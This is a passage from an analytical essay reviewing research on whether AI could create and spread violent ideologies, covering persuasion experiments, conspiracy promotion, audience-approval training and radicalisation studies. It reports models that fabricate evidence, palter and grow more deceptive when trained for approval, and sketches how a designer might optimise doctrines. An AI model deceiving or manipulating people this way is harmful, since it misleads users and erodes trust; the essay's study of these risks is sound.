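The attractor is the value at which a text would stop changing, a ÷ (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts starting at 0 end at 0.4 on average, and texts starting at 1 end at 0.6. Then a is 0.4 and s is 0.2, so the attractor is 0.5 and its strength is 0.8. A strength of 1 would mean that the starting text made no difference.

Perez and his co-authors found that toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Attractors were also stronger when the models had more freedom, so continuing a text changed it more than rephrasing it did. Most developers train their models to avoid abuse, and this training appeared to strengthen the attractors, although versions without it also drifted towards mild language.

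In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, relay messages through chains of 100 steps. At each step, the model passed on the important parts to the next AI agent. Ten texts on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, all ended up moderately confident. A post full of capital letters and exclamation marks lost nearly half its emotional intensity.

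The type of emotion mattered too. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote angry, anxious and disgusted versions of a post about a change of job. After 100 steps, 94% of the angry posts and 96% of the anxious ones still mainly expressed their original emotion, but only 4% of the disgusted ones did. When the model then rewrote the final messages for a human reader, only 59% of the angry posts stayed angry and 27% of the anxious ones stayed anxious, and most of the others became hopeful.

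This is compatible with ChatGPT's bias towards threats, because a summary can keep the warning about the ankle and drop the alarmed tone. Arguments that people find strong also outlasted weak ones when they competed in the same text, whichever political side they favoured. A sermon that passed through a hundred ordinary AI assistants would probably end up shorter and calmer, with its best arguments mostly intact. Human readers rated relayed texts as more credible than the originals but responded to them with less emotion, which makes such texts poorly suited to starting a violent movement.

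Someone who wanted a violent doctrine would not use such neutral instructions, so the experiments are better evidence about accidents than about deliberate attempts. They suggest that a vicious belief is unlikely to arise merely because models keep summarising one another's text, though the situation is different when a chatbot spends weeks agreeing with one user.

Another difficulty for a deliberate search is getting enough variety, because generating a thousand doctrines and keeping the best achieves little if they are all much the same. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had written from the same kind of online prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic average. Telling the models what to avoid, or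 raising the setting that makes their word choices more random, did little to help. A designer could add variety by starting from many human texts, but would then be searching mostly among ideas that people had already had.

### Training a model to win approval

A designer could also train the model on what audiences like. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain*, training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, campaign for election and post about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning message and, in one version of the method, also to predict the audience's comments.

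The table gives the results for that version. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. The last two columns show how often another model, acting as a checker, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
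| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but falsehood increased in five of the six cases, presumably because the simulated audience liked some of the false messages. Populist language in the election messages also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, it described the candidate as standing against the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. The training had added an enemy, which is a small step towards the tribal thinking that Althaus and his co-authors describe.

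The effects are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's news posts, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase, and Llama's posts became more accurate. El and Zou's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first result is from Llama and the second is from Qwen, trained with a different method. Qwen's vote gain with that method was 2.4 points.

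El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So training on a simulated audience can teach a model to write messages that real people prefer, at least for electronics. Both models were small and had only one round of training, and a stronger model with more training would probably improve further. But the audience only chose which message it preferred. It didn't have to believe the message, repeat it to friends or make sacrifices because of it.

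### Clicks are easy to count and violence is not

Whoever wants to improve a message by trial and error has to measure what it does, and some effects are much harder to measure than others. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 6% of readers click on a link in one version of a message and 5% click on it in another. Two groups of readers will always differ a little by chance, so the test has to be large enough to show that the gap is real. A common standard is that it should detect a real difference 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The number of people needed for each version is then roughly

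n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 follows from the 80% and 5% standards. The table applies the formula to clicks and to violence.

| Outcome | First version | Second version | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link | 6% | 5% | About 8,150 |
| Committing violence | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 2.35 million |
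| Committing violence | 1.2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 43 million |

Detecting a 20% difference in clicks takes 8,150 people per version, which a busy website can test in a day. Detecting a doubling of violence takes almost 300 times as many people, and detecting a 20% difference in violence takes more than 5,000 times as many. A search through 100 versions would take about 815,000 people for clicks and 235 million for a doubling of violence.

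About 70 of the people in the smaller violence test would have to commit violence before the designer could tell which of just two texts led to more violence. The police would probably notice long before that. The designer would also have to wait, perhaps for years, and find out which attackers had read which text.

How well a belief spreads is far easier to measure than whether it leads people to kill. Suppose adopters of one version recruit an average of 1.1 people each and adopters of another recruit 0.9. If recruits were distributed randomly among adopters, about 390 adopters of each version would be enough to tell the two apart. Real movements would need more, because a few enthusiasts usually do most of the recruiting, but probably thousands of people rather than millions. A patient designer could therefore push a belief past an average of one recruit per adopter, the point at which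 it grows by itself, without learning whether it would ever lead anyone to kill.

The designer could use something more common, such as sign-ups, as a proxy for violence, but without data on violence they couldn't tell whether a more popular version was also more violent. The version with the most sign-ups may be popular because it is entertaining or requires little of its followers. Pizzagate, for instance, spread widely but led to almost no violence.

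Human movements became violent without such tests. Their leaders relied on judgement and copied what had worked for earlier movements, and a designer with an AI could do the same. Automated trial and error is AI's clearest advantage over a human propagandist, but the numbers limit how much it can add.

### Whether simulated audiences remove the limit

If AI can simulate an audience, a designer can test a belief on millions of simulated readers without recruiting real ones. There is good evidence that such simulation works for opinions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), cited by El and Zou, asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples totalling more than 105,000 people. Across 476 effects, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, where 1 would be perfect. El and Zou also cite researchers who warn that simulated people can misrepresent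 real behaviour and exaggerate the biases in a model's training data.

For clicks and stated opinions, then, simulation can replace much of the testing, and a quick check on real people can show whether it has worked. This is not true of violence, because a simulation of 2.35 million readers would remove random error but not errors in how the model represents who becomes violent and why. If the simulated readers turned violent because of angry sermons, when real people do so because of angry friends, a larger simulation would only measure the wrong effect more precisely. Correcting the error would require data on real violence, which is still rare.

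Simulated audiences may also be least reliable for the people who matter here, the rare few who might turn violent. An audience of 20 characters is far too small to include a one-in-100,000 case. A larger audience might still lack a realistic example, since models tend to write generic stories and to make stories calmer when they retell them. A designer could ask a model to play a man on the verge of violence, but even if the result were convincing, nobody would know whether such a man would respond that way.

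The limit applies only to human audiences. Someone who wants to influence AI agents can test a message on copies of those agents as often as they like, which makes evolutionary search far more practical than it is with people.

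## How far AI conversations change minds and prompt action

A doctrine that people readily retell still needs people to accept it and act on it. Researchers have tested how far AI can bring this about by paying tens of thousands of people to talk to chatbots instructed to persuade them. Most of these experiments concern ordinary political questions, but a few involve beliefs closer to those of a dangerous movement.

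### How the experiments work

Nearly all of them share a design. A participant reads a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to a persuasion group or a control group. In the persuasion group, they exchange messages with a chatbot that argues for the statement. The control group usually chats with an AI about an unrelated subject, although in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) it watched an unrelated video. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect of the conversation is

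effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 51. The control group's one-point rise must come from something other than the chatbot's arguments, such as having thought about the question twice. Subtracting it from the persuasion group's 11-point rise gives an effect of 10 points.

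Researchers report these shifts in percentage points, but the points measure distance on a rating scale, so a shift of 10 doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) compares such a shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50. The second would be far more worrying in an ideology that needs only a few devoted followers. When the outcome is an act, such as signing a petition, a point does mean one more person in every hundred.

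### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. The researchers had 19 language models argue with people in Britain about 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants, but Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so many probably took part more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

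Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also post-trained models themselves. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and the chatbot sent the most promising of at least 12 drafts for each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching an expensive commercial model. Across the study, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The same method added only about 0.6 points to models that their developers had already refined, so it mostly helps people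 with cheap models catch up.

Instructions also made a difference. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Models that made more factual claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

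Giving models information about the listener made them barely more persuasive. The researchers gave some models people's initial views and the reasons for them, and trained others on details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Mercier had expected any gain from AI to come from tailored arguments. The result counts against him if tailoring means only using information about the person, but he also had in mind answering each objection as the person raises it, which a chatbot does with or without a profile of them. The large advantage of conversations over written messages fits his view well.

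The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, but the newer GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate. The estimated effect is still far below OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion, which was the ability to convince almost anyone.

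### AI against debaters and canvassers

Measuring how much difference AI makes requires comparing it with the people who would otherwise do the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of humans on ten British policy issues. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether their partner was human.

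| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

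The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. It also made fewer factual claims in a typical conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

AI's advantage therefore comes mostly from volume, and false claims seem to add to it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people who were told more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. That advantage may not carry over from writing to speech, which the researchers did not test, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. They also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real recruiter would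 do. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and people may find a friend more convincing than a debater or a chatbot.

Still, 48% of those who had opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. The average effect of about 13 points therefore included many people who switched sides, at least for an hour and on policy questions.

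People may also argue back less when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told they were talking to a person. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, found that a general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade.

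### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Conspiracy theories are much closer to the blood libel than arguments about a tax or a power station are, since they claim that a hidden group is doing harm, and most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence unless the table indicates otherwise.

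| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the truth requirement, GPT-4o raised and lowered belief by similar amounts, and removing its safeguards made little difference because the standard version already promoted the theories. People rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. Large changes in belief were more common, however, when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory and for 7% of those who heard the case in favour.

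Seven per cent is a large share for one short conversation, but the study admitted only people who rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75, so the results are weak evidence about people who thought it absurd. Mercier's theory would predict that people are easily persuaded of a claim they already half believe. Participants who trusted AI more changed their belief more, in both directions, while how religious or conservative they were made no reliable difference.

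The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI had probably misled them, and a chatbot then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and down to 10 after the second. But the correction came within minutes, from a source participants had agreed to listen to. A convert who had spent months among other believers would have more reasons to reject such a correction.

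### Requiring a chatbot to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In these, it often began setting out accurate facts and then argued against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, the rise in belief was 64% of that produced by the standard model. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context, a way of misleading people that psychologists call paltering.

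GPT-5.2 behaved as though it already had such a rule. Although it had permission to lie, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of its conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok did as instructed at least 88% of the time, and between 41% and 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. All four developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed, but the results show that a very capable model can refuse to promote the theories, although most of the models tested did not refuse.

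Lies were less useful in arguments about policy. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. The subject probably explains the difference. Both sides of a debate about immigration can cite real facts, whereas 91% of the conspiracy theories were rated false in fact-checks, so an honest advocate had few true facts to cite for them.

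Requiring AI systems to tell the truth would therefore most hinder ideologies that depend on false reports, as the blood libel does. It would do less against doctrines built on real grievances, and almost nothing against claims about destiny or the will of God, which nobody can check. Someone designing a violent movement could also avoid the requirement by running a free model without it. But a company that trained its chatbot to be truthful would make it less likely to encourage dangerous beliefs by accident.

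### Signing, giving and posting

An opinion reported on a rating scale does no harm by itself, so the effect on behaviour matters more. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots asked people in Britain to sign real petitions, on subjects ranging from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Persuasion increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

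Two experiments found little relationship between how much an AI changed people's opinions and how much it increased signing. The first compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. But the result for facts also suggests that changing opinions and getting signatures are different tasks. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which combined all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

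One reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed (persuasion) mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures (mobilisation) came mainly from those who already had. This is the experiments' most important result for the danger of AI-made ideologies, because it suggests that a new doctrine is less essential. It strengthens the earlier objection to Mercier, that someone who wanted violence would not need converts if enough people already shared an old hatred.

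The conspiracy experiments showed the opposite pattern, with large changes in belief but small ones in behaviour. Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 of their participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. For Gemini, the rise was about 4 points. Yet the conversations changed private belief by similar amounts in both directions.

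People whose belief changed more also tended to change their posts more. The researchers suggest that participants were wary of sharing something that might be false, because it could damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot could create many private believers who recruit almost nobody, and the belief's reproduction number would stay far below 1. But the posts were imaginary, and the participants had been believers for only a few minutes. Wariness may also disappear in a group where the belief is normal and sharing it wins approval. Signing a petition for a respected charity doesn't carry the same reputational risk, which may be why people did it so readily.

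Two studies of whether talking to an AI changes how much people donate had different results. In the last of their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found no such effect. People who discussed a donation with an AI adviser found it more trustworthy and convincing than others found human advisers, but they gave neither more nor less than people who had talked to a human or to nobody. The results may differ because an AI giving advice behaves differently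 from one instructed to raise money. Cheung's findings also suggest that people's trust in a chatbot is not a reliable measure of its influence on them.

Results from one country do not necessarily hold in another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and in one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between countries and topics. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. Most of the large studies took place in Britain and the United States, and nobody knows how well their results apply to countries where mass violence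 is more likely.

### How quickly the effects fade

A month after one of the first British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained. Much less remained in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to their AI and human persuaders, mostly about ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about donating received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

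*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which one chatbot conversation reduced hostility between parties only briefly. A single conversation with an AI is therefore a poor basis for a lifelong ideology. Religions and political movements rely on repeated contact, such as weekly meetings.

Some arithmetic shows how much repetition could matter. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of the effect is left after a month. If they have one conversation a month, the total effect just after each conversation climbs towards

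10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80% is left after a week. With one conversation a week, the total therefore climbs towards

10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 points

A 50-point shift would take someone from firm opposition to firm support. But this estimate assumes that the fortieth conversation works as well as the first, which is very unlikely once the person has heard the best arguments, so 50 points is more of an upper limit than a prediction.

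### From single issues to an ideology

All these experiments changed one opinion at a time, and persuading someone to favour a higher minimum wage is much less than converting them to a revolutionary ideology. There is slight evidence that a change in one belief can spread to others. In the conspiracy experiments, people who heard the case for one theory also became somewhat more inclined to believe others that the chatbot had never mentioned. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people can come to believe in more conspiracies without wanting to kill the supposed conspirators.

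Views that people hold as part of their identity seem harder to change. In a *Nature* study conducted during the 2024 US presidential election, likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points, Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reported. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, but less than half the shift chatbots produced on British policy issues. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, so political loyalty does not make people equally resistant everywhere.

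Strong views may even harden when challenged. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed political choices with chatbots. Moderates who were open to other arguments seemed the easiest to convince, while some people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This finding is tentative because it comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations. If it holds, chatbots would struggle to make an extremist moderate or convert them to the opposite extreme, but might meet no such resistance when confirming someone's extreme views.

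The acts in these studies were also very easy. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the £1 that participants could donate was money they had only just received. People who join a persecuted sect can lose their friends, and people who commit violence can be imprisoned or killed. A 20-point rise in signatures cannot be used to estimate the rise in acts that perhaps one person in 100,000 would commit. The 14,779 people in the petition experiments probably included no one who would commit such an act.

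Participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to listen, and it is much harder to get the attention of people who can close the window. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the studies' impressive results have not carried over to the real world.

The findings that carry over are narrower than the headline results. AI can shift a half-formed view, supply more arguments than a human can, and prompt sympathisers to take an easy first step. That step matters because movements have often used small commitments to lead people to larger ones. But the experiments measured only the first step, and most people who sign a petition do nothing further.

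### Months with the same assistant

A critic could say that these experiments miss the real danger, because a nine-minute conversation with a stranger won't make anyone give up their faith. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some tell them things they tell nobody else. An assistant that had earned someone's trust with good advice on work and health could gradually change their outlook, and they might never notice the attempt.

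Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views differ, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

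Kalla concludes that the usual experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The result is the best evidence so far on long-term use, and it counts heavily against the idea that an assistant can change users' views unnoticed while helping with other things. One likely reason for the small effect is that people seldom bring up economic policy when they want help with everyday tasks such as email. The conspiracy experiments are also somewhat reassuring, because frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than other people.

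But the critic's case does not depend on stealth. The chatbot in Kalla's experiment worked against its users' existing views, on a subject most of them probably cared little about. Someone drawn into an AI-made faith would more likely raise the subject themselves, return to it every night and hear a chatbot agree with them. These sessions would be more like the open conversation than the hidden one. An average over 3,160 people would also hide a profound change in one or two of them, and among millions of potential users, that rate would mean hundreds or thousands of people.

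Evidence on repeated, open-ended conversations is only beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset from people who discussed the same topic with a chatbot each week for four weeks and reported how persuaded they felt each time. The topics were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation. Most people take much longer than four weeks to change their religion or politics, but researchers could not ethically assign anyone to spend a year with a chatbot that preached a violent creed.

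## What moves people to violence: messages or social ties

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a violent movement, so they compare people who joined one with similar people who did not, or places that happened to receive propaganda because of their geography with places that did not. The results indicate how many believers ever act, and whether those who do are responding to messages or to people they know. Chatbots make these two influences harder to separate, because they produce messages but some users treat them as friends.

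### Ninety-nine in a hundred never act

*Understanding Political Radicalization*, by the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), separates radical opinion from radical action and pictures each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think the cause justifies violence, to the few who feel personally obliged to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. Someone can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other.

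Far more people approve of political violence than commit it. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action. If the number was 500, one person acted for every hundred who approved. They conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. The figure is rough, because answering a poll requires no commitment and nobody has an exact count of those who acted, but similar gaps between thought and action exist outside politics. In one survey, 91% of college students reported having thought about killing someone.

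People also turn to violence without holding radical ideas. Some join a violent group to avenge a relative, gain status or escape their problems, and others join because someone they love has. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a comparison of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 radicals from the same countries who shared some of their aims but had not turned to violence. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam than the radicals, and many had come to violence through peer pressure and a code of honour that rewarded it.

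The number of converts is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an AI-made doctrine is. If 100,000 people came to approve of violence because of it and 1% acted, there would be 1,000 attackers. But the 1% figure comes from movements that already had preachers, militant friends and training camps. People who had only a chatbot to persuade them might act far less often.

### What violent people have in common

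*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from democratic countries to find which characteristics correlate with radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The table gives some of the correlations for radical behaviour, which ranges from politically motivated violence to terrorism.

| Factor | Correlation with radical behaviour | Estimates combined |
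|---|---|---|
| Previous imprisonment | 0.63 | 2 |
| Being male | 0.39 | 7 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 | 2 |
| Criminal history | 0.35 | 4 |
| Online contact with extremists | 0.31 | 2 |
| Deviant or radical friends | 0.30 | 4 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 | 11 |
| Radical family | 0.18 | 2 |
| Education | −0.04 | 13 |

Friends and radical attitudes have the same correlation with behaviour (0.30), so these figures don't settle whether ties or beliefs matter more. Both correlations are modest, each accounting for only 9% of the variation in behaviour between people. Radical attitudes correlated more strongly with saying that one would use violence (0.48) than with using it.

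Most of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Radical friends may draw someone into violence, but people inclined to violence may also choose radical friends. Even a real cause may predict little when the outcome is so rare. If contact with extremists tripled a person's chance of committing an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, almost everyone with such contacts would still never commit one.

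*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the 12 strongest correlates of violent intentions against one another in a survey of 10,407 people in 40 countries. Three consistently kept a strong link with willingness to use violence after the researchers controlled for the others: finding moral excuses for violence, an obsessive passion for the cause, and a feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. Among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, the first two were also linked to violent intentions, but the link with perceived discrimination was weaker.

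A doctrine can supply ready-made moral excuses, and a persuasive one might intensify a grievance, so the study is a reason not to dismiss messages. But it did not include radical friends among the 12 factors, and it measured only what people said they were willing to do.

Research on media exposure has a similar weakness. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) found only four experimental studies, compared with 49 observational ones. In the experiments, a single exposure to material that might radicalise people raised their support for violence by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could have been due to chance. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw the material would score higher than about 53% of those who did not. Among people with aggressive personalities, the effect was 0.13 standard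 deviations.

The observational studies found stronger links. Coming across radical content online correlated with radical behaviour at 0.23, and actively engaging with it correlated at 0.28. Watching television was almost unrelated to radical attitudes. But people who seek out radical content often agree with it already, and Wolfowicz and colleagues rated the evidence as low in quality.

Conversation may be more persuasive than the films and articles in those experiments. Kalla's openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion on economic policy more than four times as far. But approval of violence is probably much harder to change than a view on economic policy, and most people who approve of it never act.

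### Friends before doctrine

The classic study of how people join a demanding movement is *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), by the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark. They observed an early American branch of the Unification Church, a small group in the San Francisco area that expected God to transform the world within a few years. Converts were usually under strain, had been looking for religious answers, and met the group at a turning point such as a move or the loss of a job. After that, conversion depended on a close bond with a member and weak ties to anyone outside who might object.

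Lofland and Stark distinguished people who professed the belief from those who devoted their lives to it. That devotion generally required intense daily contact with other members, often in a shared house. The distinction resembles the gap between opinion and action in the two pyramids. The study is limited because it covered one small, peaceful group and worked mainly backwards from people who had joined. Many others may have had similar strains and friendships but stayed away.

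Later research found similar patterns among jihadists. McCauley and Moskalenko report that the psychiatrist Marc Sageman traced family and friendship links among 172 participants and found that these links were central to how people became involved. Some developed a radical ideology only after joining. The political scientist Mohammed Hafez found that most foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. These studies, too, looked at people who joined. Almost everybody has friends, so the studies need a comparison with people who held the same beliefs but stayed at home.

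Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) provides one, although its subjects were non-violent. In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign took mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the campaign began. McAdam found the volunteers' application forms, which gave their reasons for volunteering and listed people they wanted the organisers to keep informed. Of 959 accepted applicants, 720 went and 239 withdrew.

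The two groups had expressed similar values, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had stronger ties to other people who were going. Because the applicants had filled in the forms beforehand, they could not adjust their reasons to fit what they later did. But McAdam could not assign friends at random, and people with activist friends may have been more committed in ways the forms did not show. The study also included only people who had already applied. Ties may explain which of them went to Mississippi, but speeches, sermons and news reports may have helped form their beliefs.

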